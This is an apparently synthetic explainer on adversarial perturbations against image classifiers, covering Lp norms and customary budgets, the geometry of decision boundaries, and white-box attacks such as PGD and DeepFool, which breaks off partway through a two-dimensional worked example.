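# Adversarial perturbation size and visibility: how geometric attacks shrink image changes, and what people can see

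## Perturbations, norms and what they mean in pixel values

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They slightly altered the pixels of pictures that a good classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then gave them different labels. On some datasets, a person could not tell the altered pictures from the originals.

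In the large literature that followed, researchers nearly always need to measure how big a change is. They usually use a norm, a formula that turns the whole change into a single length, and assume that people cannot see a change with a small enough norm. Geometric attacks, which look for the shortest route from an image to a point where its label changes, have made these norms very small. Whether a smaller norm also makes a perturbation harder to see depends on people as well as geometry. The first step in answering that question is to work out what the norms mean in pixel values.

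### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 channel values. An ordinary 8-bit file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level. Most papers divide the values by 255, so they lie between 0 and 1 and a grey level equals 1/255, or about 0.0039.

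Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a function $F$ that gives every class a probability. The label is the class with the highest one:

$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, where $\delta$ lists the change to each channel of each pixel. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) counts $x+\delta$ as an adversarial example if the classifier labels $x$ correctly, labels $x+\delta$ differently, and the distance between the two images is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Anyone with the model can check the labels. Most of the difficulty comes from using the distance condition as a substitute for "looks the same".

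An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific one, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. Either way, the perturbation must move the image across a decision boundary, the set of inputs where the classifier's top two classes tie. The image's boundary distance is the norm of the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

### Four ways to measure one change

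The norms in common use come from one formula with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With $p=2$, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. As $p$ grows without limit, the largest absolute change dominates the sum, so the L-infinity norm (L∞) equals that change. L0 counts the entries that changed, and researchers call it a norm although it isn't strictly one.

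In a grey-scale image of four pixels, one perturbation adds 3 grey levels to the first pixel and subtracts 4 from the third. Another changes each of the four pixels by 2 grey levels.

| Change, in grey levels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 |
| (+2, −2, +2, −2) | 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 | 2 |

The spread-out change is larger than the concentrated one under L0 and L1, but smaller under L2 and L∞. On the 0–1 scale, every entry except the L0 count is divided by 255, so the L2 norm of 5 becomes about 0.020.

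Papers count L0 differently on colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three channels change. Sharif and colleagues give 3,072 as the largest possible L0 on a 32 × 32 colour image, so they count each channel separately (32 × 32 × 3). The same perturbation can therefore have an L0 three times as large in one paper as in another.

### Two attack problems

A fixed-budget attack takes the permitted size as given and does as much damage as it can within it:

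$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which training reduces. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the L∞ version in one step. They computed the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each channel, and moved every channel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raised the loss.

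Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a many-step version called projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly takes a small step and, if the image is then outside the budget, projects it back in. For L∞, projection means clipping, so if the budget is 8 grey levels and a channel differs from its original value by 10, the difference is clipped to 8. Twenty steps of 2 grey levels each, within a budget of 8, reduced the accuracy of one of their CIFAR-10 networks from 87.3% to 45.8%, even though they had trained it specifically to resist such attacks.

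A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round. The label must change, and the attacker wants the smallest perturbation that changes it:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \ne C(x), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps all $n$ channel values within the valid range for an image. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted form of this problem with the L2 norm. They could not solve it exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen wrong label, and searched over the weight for the smallest perturbation that still produced that label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) presents the two problems together and calls the resulting perturbations "constrained" and "optimized".

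This difference affects how the attacked images look. A fixed-budget attack does not minimise the perturbation, so it tends to use the whole budget even on images where a fraction would have been enough. Its result is a success rate at one value of $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. If those distances were exact, the success rate at any budget would be the share of images whose distance fits within it. The distances cannot be recovered from a success rate at one budget, and relying on a single budget can also mislead when comparing models. The experiments in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) indicate that a ranking of models at one $\varepsilon$ may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one.

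Computing the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary is infeasible for large networks. An attack can fail to find a perturbation within the budget even when one exists, and the norm of the perturbation found by a minimum-norm attack is only an upper bound on the distance.

### What the attacker can see

All of the methods above need gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute with them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals but can submit inputs and ask for labels, perhaps only a limited number of times. This is a label-only attack (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), and each image submitted is a query. The attacker learns which side of the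 boundary an image falls on, but not how close it is to the boundary.

"Black-box" is a looser term. Mądry and colleagues apply it to transfer attacks, where the attacker builds the perturbation on one network and tries it on another without querying the target. Access to the target changes the results a good deal. Seven steps of PGD left the CIFAR-10 network with 50.0% accuracy when computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy.

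### Converting norms to grey levels

An L∞ norm converts directly: multiply by 255. The customary 8/255 means that no channel moves by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

An L2 norm depends on how many channels share the change. For an image with $n$ channel values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left-hand inequality becomes an equality when only one channel value changes, and the right-hand one does when every channel value changes by the same magnitude. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 channel values, and $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 norm of up to 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size for classifiers of larger photographs, has 150,528 channel values, which raises the maximum to about 12.2. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues produces an L2 norm at or near the maximum because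 it changes nearly every channel value by the full L∞ budget.

Dividing the L2 norm by $\sqrt{n}$ and multiplying by 255 gives the root-mean-square change per channel in grey levels, a kind of average that weights large changes more heavily.

| Budget (0–1 scale) | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 4/255 | L2 up to 0.87 | L2 up to 6.1 |
| L∞ = 8/255 | L2 up to 1.74 | L2 up to 12.2 |
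| L∞ = 16/255 | L2 up to 3.5 | L2 up to 24.3 |
| L2 = 0.5 | average 2.3 grey levels | average 0.33 grey levels |

An L2 norm of 0.5 therefore means an average change of a little over two grey levels on the small image, but only a third of a level on the large one, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. The large image would need an L2 norm of 3.5, seven times as much, to have the same average change. L2 norms from different resolutions can be compared only after this division.

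The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed across channels. On the small image, an L2 norm of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3 grey levels in every channel, 8 levels in 254 of the 3,072 channels, or 127 levels in just one. Neither an L2 budget of 0.5 nor an L∞ budget of 8/255 contains the other, because the one-channel change is far outside the L∞ budget, and the L∞ budget allows an L2 norm more than three times 0.5.

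### Where the customary budgets came from

Szegedy and colleagues set no threshold. They divided the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values in the image, the conversion just described, and judged whether the result was small, according to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, 2015).

Goodfellow and colleagues first justified the L∞ budget by the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so they reasoned that a sensible classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every element is smaller than that. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the number scale of the network they attacked. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they went up to 0.25, about 64 grey levels.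 They justified this instead by noting that MNIST pixels are close to pure ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits. They also used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they had first rescaled those images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that figure does not convert to 25 grey levels.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried ImageNet budgets from 2 to 128 grey levels on all 50,000 validation images. At 128, the one-step attack made pictures unrecognisable even to people. The paper's later experiments kept to 16 or below because such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)", though no viewing experiment was run to check this. Mądry and colleagues then trained and tested with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. They also pointed out that no classifier can withstand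 changes of more than 0.5 per pixel, because an attacker could then turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

Benchmarks made these conventions standard. For *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these values from earlier papers, on the understanding that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. The budgets therefore rest on precedent, an argument about storage precision and researchers' own impressions of their images, which together are weak evidence for any claim about what people see.

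### Why researchers kept norms

Norms do not match human vision exactly. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) acknowledges that imperceptibility is hard to measure and that the norm is an approximation. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), two perturbations had the same L∞ norm of 16, but the one with the smaller L2 norm was easier to see.

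Norms remain in use because they are convenient. Computing one takes a single pass over the pixels. Projecting a perturbation onto a budget means clipping it for L∞, or scaling the whole perturbation down until its length fits for L2. Norms help even more with certification, which means proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) expresses an L∞ budget as a set of linear constraints, one pair per channel, which an exact solver can handle directly. L1, L2 and L∞ can also each be the quantity to minimise without adding integer variables, which make such a program slow to solve. A distance modelled on human vision has none of these advantages by default.

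*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a more principled defence of using norms. A model that fails the well-defined test of resisting norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail harder tests, although passing does not make it safe against realistic attackers. This is a good reason to use norms for testing models, but it does not support the assumption that a change with a small norm is invisible.

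### Two meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers use "imperceptible" both for changes that nobody notices and for changes that still let everybody see the same object. Gilmer and colleagues call the first kind an "indistinguishable perturbation", which a person cannot detect by comparison with the original. They call the second a "content-preserving perturbation", which may be obvious as long as it preserves the content. Their example of the second kind is a pirate who streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter, where viewers tolerate odd cropping or a thick border because they can still watch the fight.

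Testing whether people notice a perturbation requires a different experiment from testing whether they can still recognize the image. To test noticing, a researcher shows people the original and altered images and asks whether they can tell them apart. The answer depends on how long they look and how hard they try. To test recognition, the researcher shows only the altered image and asks what it is. People can easily notice a perturbation and still recognize the image, as they do with snow on a television screen.

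The customary budgets mix two criteria, whether people notice the change and whether they can still recognize the image. Goodfellow and colleagues' precision argument is about noticing. Their case for 0.25 on MNIST is about recognition, as is the condition that Croce and colleagues attach to 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the perturbations in recent work were usually large enough to see, even though much of the field still described its attacks as stealthy.

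Researchers also disagree about which meaning should count. For Sharif and colleagues, an adversarial example is dangerous when people don't recognise it as one, because a guard who spots a disguise can stop the person wearing it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, replies that often nobody watches the inputs to systems running at scale, so an attacker gains little from hiding. He would drop the distance condition and require only that the true class stay the same while the model misclassifies the image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change, and did not find a compelling one.

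## Theory: why the nearest decision boundary is so close

Most images lie much nearer to a decision boundary than their resistance to random noise would suggest. Geometry explains much of this gap. In the simplest case, the classifier's boundary is perfectly flat, and a short formula gives the smallest perturbation exactly. Real boundaries curve, so the formula is only approximate for them.

### The distance to a flat boundary

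Take a classifier with two classes that multiplies each channel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses its label by the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

The boundary is the set of images where $f(x)=0$, and the vector $w$ is normal (perpendicular) to it. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, so the perturbed image reaches the boundary when $w\cdot\delta = -f(x)$.

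For the L2 norm, $w\cdot\delta$ equals the length of $w$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine never exceeds 1 in size, so $|f(x)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$. The shortest perturbation makes the cosine as large as possible by pointing straight along the normal vector:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

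For the L∞ norm, suppose no channel may move by more than $t$. Channel $i$ can then shift the score by at most $t|w_i|$, and all the channels together can shift it by at most $t\|w\|_1$. The best perturbation moves every channel by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad \delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

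This has the same form as the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, so that attack is optimal when the boundary is flat. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove the formula by growing a cube around the image until a corner touches the boundary. They also cover the L1 norm, where the distance is $|f(x)|$ divided by the largest weight, and the best perturbation changes only the channel with that weight.

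Suppose four channels have weights (4, −2, 2, 1) and an image has a score of 90, measured in grey levels. The weights have an L2 norm of 5 and an L1 norm of 9, and the largest weight is 4. Each perturbation in the table lowers the score by exactly 90.

| Perturbation, in grey levels | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in L2: (−14.4, +7.2, −7.2, −3.6) | 32.4 | **18** | 14.4 |
| Smallest in L∞: (−10, +10, −10, −10) | 40 | 20 | **10** |
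| Smallest in L1: (−22.5, 0, 0, 0) | **22.5** | 22.5 | 22.5 |

With more than two classes, each class $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and score $f_k(x)$, and there is a flat boundary between each pair of classes. The L2 distance from an image with label $y$ to its boundary with class $k$ is

$$\frac{|f_k(x)-f_y(x)|}{\|w_k-w_y\|_2}$$

The image's distance to the nearest decision boundary is the smallest of these values. The class with the nearest boundary may not have the second-highest score. For example, if a class trails by 2 points and its weight difference has length 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. If another class trails by 3 points but its weight difference has length 10, its boundary is only 0.3 away.

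### How the L2 and L∞ distances compare

Dividing one formula by the other shows that the L2 distance is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ times the L∞ distance. This ratio is 1 if the classifier uses a single channel and $\sqrt n$ if all $n$ channels have weights of the same magnitude.

Weights drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fall close to the upper end. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, their average magnitude is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so $\|w\|_1$ is about $n\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, while $\|w\|_2$ is about $\sigma\sqrt n$. Therefore

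$$\frac{\text{L2 distance}}{\text{L∞ distance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

Franceschi and colleagues prove this limit for a weight vector with a random direction. The ratio is about 44 for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 310 for a 224 × 224 one.

The ratio also hardly varies from one random boundary to another, according to Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. In their simulation of 10,000 cases in 3,000 dimensions, practically none differed from the expected value by more than 0.05. They give the limit as $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, which must be the ratio divided by $\sqrt n$, because an L2 norm can't be smaller than an L∞ norm.

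Suppose a 224 × 224 image is an L2 distance of 0.3 from the decision boundary, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary then has a root-mean-square change of about 0.2 grey levels per channel. The L∞ distance is 0.3/310, or about 0.00097, so the smallest L∞ perturbation changes every channel by about 0.25 grey levels. The L2 norm of this L∞ perturbation is about 0.38, about 25% above the minimum of 0.3.

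For the same image, the L1 formula with Gaussian weights would change one channel by more than 20 times its full range, which is impossible. These formulas leave out the requirement that channel values stay between 0 and 1, which forces a real L1 attack to spread its change over many channels.

### Why random noise has to be so much larger

A random perturbation is nearly parallel to the decision boundary, so little of its length moves the image toward it. If $v$ is a random direction of length 1, moving a distance $t$ along it changes the score by $t\,\|w\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the normal vector. The squared components of $v$ sum to 1, and by symmetry each of the $n$ components has the same average square, $1/n$. This also holds for the component along the normal vector, so $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. To reach the boundary, random noise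 must be about $\sqrt n$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that reaches it.

For the 224 × 224 image above, $\sqrt n$ is about 388, so random noise needs an L2 norm of about 116. This is an average change of 77 grey levels per channel, compared with 0.2 for the best perturbation.

On the 0–1 scale, the average noise per channel is 116/388 = 0.3, the same number as the L2 boundary distance. The two match because the factor of $\sqrt n$ cancels. If it takes random noise averaging 0.3 per channel to make a classifier with a flat boundary fail, the boundary is only about 0.3 away in L2, however many channels the image has. An attacker can spread that 0.3 over 150,528 channels, so a classifier that tolerates a lot of random noise can still be fooled by changing each channel by a fraction of a grey level on average.

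Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. They pick $m$ random directions and let the attacker use any combination of them. If the boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation that the attacker can build is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

times the true minimum, because the random directions capture about $m/n$ of the squared length of the normal vector. With $m=1$ the factor is $\sqrt n$, as for pure noise, and with $m=n$ it is 1. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions still needs a perturbation only 10 times the minimum.

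The theorem guarantees this factor with high probability, within limits that depend on $m$. The limits are tight for 250 or more directions but loose for a single one. At the probability setting the paper uses for its illustration, the limits for a single direction are about 0.3 and 33 times $\sqrt n$, so $\sqrt n$ gives only a rough scale for one draw of noise.

### When the boundary bends

The theorem also covers curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues fit two balls at each point of the boundary between two classes, one on each side. Each is the largest ball that touches the boundary at that point and stays inside its class's region. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius of all these balls, so a flat boundary has a curvature of 0 and a sphere of radius $R$ has a curvature of $1/R$.

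A random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so even a slight bend can matter. If the boundary is at distance $D$, the noise travels about $\sqrt n\,D$ before it would meet a flat boundary. Over that length, a boundary with radius $R$ bends away by roughly

$$\frac{(\sqrt n\,D)^2}{2R} = \frac{nD^2}{2R}$$

This is small compared with $D$ only if $R$ is much larger than $nD/2$. The condition in the theorem has the same form:

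$$R \ \ge\ 5c\,\frac{n}{m}\,D$$

Here $c$ depends on $m$ and on the probability required, and is close to 1 when $m$ is large. If the condition holds for every class close enough to matter, the factor $\sqrt{n/m}$ still applies, with slightly wider limits. The condition applies only to boundaries between pairs of classes, so any sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

The condition is very strict for pure noise. On the example image, with $D=0.3$ and $m=1$, the radius would have to exceed 225,000 even if $c$ were 1, and $c$ can be far larger for a single direction. The greatest distance between two valid 224 × 224 images is only 388. For a random 1% of the dimensions, at the probability setting above, the required radius falls to about 165. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a boundary can violate it and still behave as the formula predicts.

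Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on LeNet, a small early network, and on the larger VGG-F and VGG-19. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation, first in the whole space and then within a random set of directions. They divided the ratio of the two lengths by $\sqrt{n/m}$, so a perfect prediction would give 1. With $m$ at 1% of $n$, the averages were 1.05 for LeNet on MNIST, 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 for both VGG networks on ImageNet. Individual results varied more on the small images, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on MNIST and less than 0.1 on ImageNet.

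This is good evidence for the ratio. It is weaker evidence for the distances themselves, because the same kind of approximate search produced both lengths, and an error common to both would cancel out in the ratio. Fawzi and colleagues also did not measure the curvature in their theorem, which they considered too hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where different classes met.

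Franceschi and colleagues reached similar results with a looser condition, which only requires the nearby boundary to fit between two parallel planes. They added several kinds of random noise to 200 ImageNet images and found the noise size at which 1.5% of the noisy copies changed label on VGG-19. Their formula predicted this size well, even though they fitted its one free constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They also found that most images kept their label when stored with 3 bits per channel, which leaves 8 possible values instead of 256. The rounding errors are large but behave much like random noise.

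The prediction was less accurate when Franceschi and colleagues confined the noise to nearly white pixels. The noise should have needed to be between $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt n$ and $2\sqrt n$ times the minimum, but some images with many white pixels needed more. They think this is probably because white pixels are often background, so the noise no longer has a random direction relative to the boundary.

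### How to recognise the smallest perturbation

For a smooth boundary of any shape, the smallest L2 perturbation meets two conditions:

- It ends on the boundary. If it went past the boundary, a shorter perturbation in the same direction would be enough.
- It is parallel to the normal vector at the point where it ends. If it leaned to one side, sliding the endpoint along the boundary would shorten it.

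If $F(x)$ is the difference between the scores of the two classes, the conditions are

$$F(x+\delta)=0, \qquad \delta = \lambda\,\nabla F(x+\delta)$$

for some number $\lambda$. The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the normal vector. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, design an attack around these conditions, and several other geometric attacks use the same facts. The second condition needs a small correction when channels reach the limits of their range. A channel that is already at 0 can't go lower, so the best valid perturbation may not be exactly parallel to the normal vector.

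With a single flat boundary, only the smallest perturbation meets both conditions. With a curved boundary, larger ones can meet them too. For example, if an image lies inside a circular region of radius 10, 4 units from the centre, the nearest boundary point is 6 units away and the farthest, in the opposite direction, is 14 units away. The straight lines to both points are perpendicular to the circle, so a perturbation ending at the farthest point would also meet both conditions.

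Curvature rules out some of these false solutions. Where the boundary wraps around the image, a boundary point can be the closest one only if the radius of curvature there is at least as large as its distance from the image. The near point passes because the radius of 10 is greater than its distance of 6, but the far point fails because its distance is 14. This test is local, so measurements at the near point wouldn't reveal a third class whose region begins 5 units away in another direction. An attack can therefore verify that small adjustments won't shorten its perturbation, but it can't rule out a shorter one elsewhere.

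### Measured boundaries

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many separate directions reach a boundary within a short distance. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two versions of the ResNet-50 network. One version had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data.

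For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the label, then the smallest one at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. Every perturbed image had to stay within the valid pixel range. Some earlier studies had instead clipped the pixel values afterwards, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked two of those methods on 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still exactly at right angles.

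They also searched for the boundary along 100 random directions in each subspace (the set of all combinations of the first few directions). The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. The table gives each network's accuracy after perturbations of a given L2 norm along the first and tenth directions.

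| L2 norm | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

On the ordinary network, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per channel, was enough to cross the decision boundary in each of the first ten directions for every image tested. Paiton and colleagues argue that their results show whole regions of adversarial examples close to ordinary images, contradicting Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples might be isolated points.

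As with any minimum-norm attack, these distances are upper bounds. The averages for random directions exclude every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range. These made up up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, so including them would raise the averages.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

At least 41 of these 50 directions exist because the decision boundaries are curved. If there were only two classes and the boundary between them were flat, the first perturbation would follow the normal vector, and every direction at right angles to it would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an image would have at most nine flat boundaries around it, so the search would find at most nine directions.

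The boundary can bend sharply. Suppose an image's nearest boundary point is 0.1 away, and the boundary is 0.25 away in a perpendicular direction, both plausible distances for the ordinary network. A single circular arc through both points would have a radius of only about 0.36. At the same probability setting as before, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues would require a radius of about 120 here, even for a random 1% of the dimensions.

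Yet their prediction worked well on real networks. Both findings can be true if boundaries are nearly flat in most directions and curved in a few. Random directions almost always miss the curved ones, while an attack searches for them. Paiton and colleagues found this pattern when they measured curvature directly. Curvature was much larger within the subspaces their search found than within random ones. At every point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

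They took these measurements on 50 images, in ten directions per image. Curvature requires a smooth boundary, so they built their networks from smooth functions. Many networks instead use piecewise-linear functions, which give boundaries with creases. They also tested two earlier curvature formulas on spheres, where the right answer is 1 divided by the radius, and both gave large errors. They acknowledge that the earlier studies may still have been correct for the cases those studies examined, but the older curvature figures should be read with some caution.

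### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images. In the table, perturbations of norm 0.25 along the first direction left the ordinary network with 1.9% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 79.9%. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, especially in the directions that attacks find. The training method affected distance and curvature more than the architecture did. A larger network, WideResNet-70, showed broadly the same pattern, although its curvature test used only ten images. Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network once, after seeing little variation across five training runs on MNIST.

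The flatter network's boundaries were farther away, so flatness doesn't explain why boundaries are close. That distance depends on what the network has learned. The theory takes it as given and predicts only how much larger random noise must be to cross the boundary.

The prediction also fails when the distance is large. For the adversarially trained network, the median distance to the boundary was roughly between 0.5 and 1. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.8 would require random noise averaging 0.8 of the full range in every channel, about 204 grey levels. Most images could not hold that much noise, since even a mid-grey channel can move by only half the range before it reaches black or white. On MNIST, where most pixels are already near black or white, the pixel limits interfered even with the search for adversarial directions, which found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the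 images.

None of the formulas takes human vision into account. Paiton and colleagues judged by eye, without a viewing experiment, that the changes became noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one. They also found no consistent L2 norm at which an image became ambiguous. A ship with a perturbation of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a perturbation of 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

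## White-box experiments: how geometric attacks shrink the perturbation

Real boundaries are curved, so an attacker who has the model's gradients can only apply the flat-boundary formula to an approximation and then correct the result. DeepFool, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and SuperDeepFool make this correction in different ways. Other attacks make little use of geometry and rely on a general optimisation method instead. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the best attacks of both kinds find perturbations of nearly the same length, about a third as long as DeepFool's.

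### DeepFool: linearise, project, repeat

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a classifier that has two classes and chooses between them by the sign of a score $f(x)$. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. **Linearise.** DeepFool computes the score and its gradient, $v$, at the current image $x_i$. Together they define a flat approximation of the boundary, which would be exact if the gradient were the same everywhere.
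2. **Project.** It moves the image to the nearest point on that flat surface:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|v\|_2^2}\,v$$

3. **Check the label.** If the label has changed, the attack stops. Otherwise it linearises again at the new image.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where the two classes have equal scores, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

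When there are more than two classes, DeepFool uses the flat-boundary formula to estimate the distance to each rival class's boundary, with the gradients at the current image in place of fixed weights. It then steps towards the nearest boundary. It recalculates the distances after each step, so it can switch to a different rival class partway through. An L∞ version does the same with the L∞ formula.

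DeepFool is greedy, in that each step takes the shortest route from the latest image without minimising the total distance from the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation, but it is fast, needing fewer than three steps on their networks.

They compared it with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and the weighted-sum method of Szegedy and colleagues. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image.

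| Network | DeepFool | Weighted-sum method | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | not run | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not run | 0.047 |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations were about 25 times smaller than those of the one-step attack. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's setup. The one-step attack is designed for L∞, but the table reports L2 norms. The attack also used the same $\varepsilon$ for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so many images were changed more than necessary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured L∞ norms on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times smaller.

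DeepFool's perturbations were about 4% to 23% smaller than the weighted-sum method's across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The improvement in speed was much larger. On Network in Network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the weighted-sum method took more than 50.

### Two errors in a two-dimensional example

Consider an "image" with only two channels, $x$ and $y$, and no limits on their values. The classifier changes its label when this score becomes negative:

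$$f(x,y) = 1 - x - 0.5y - y^2$$

The original image is at (0, 0), where the score is 1 and the gradient is (−1, −0.5). The squared length of the gradient is 1.25, so DeepFool's first step is

$$(0,0) - \frac{1}{1.25}(-1,\,-0.5) = (0.8,\ 0.4)$$

This perturbation has a norm of 0.894. The score at the new point is 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.16 = −0.16, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. (The extra 2% is left out here.)

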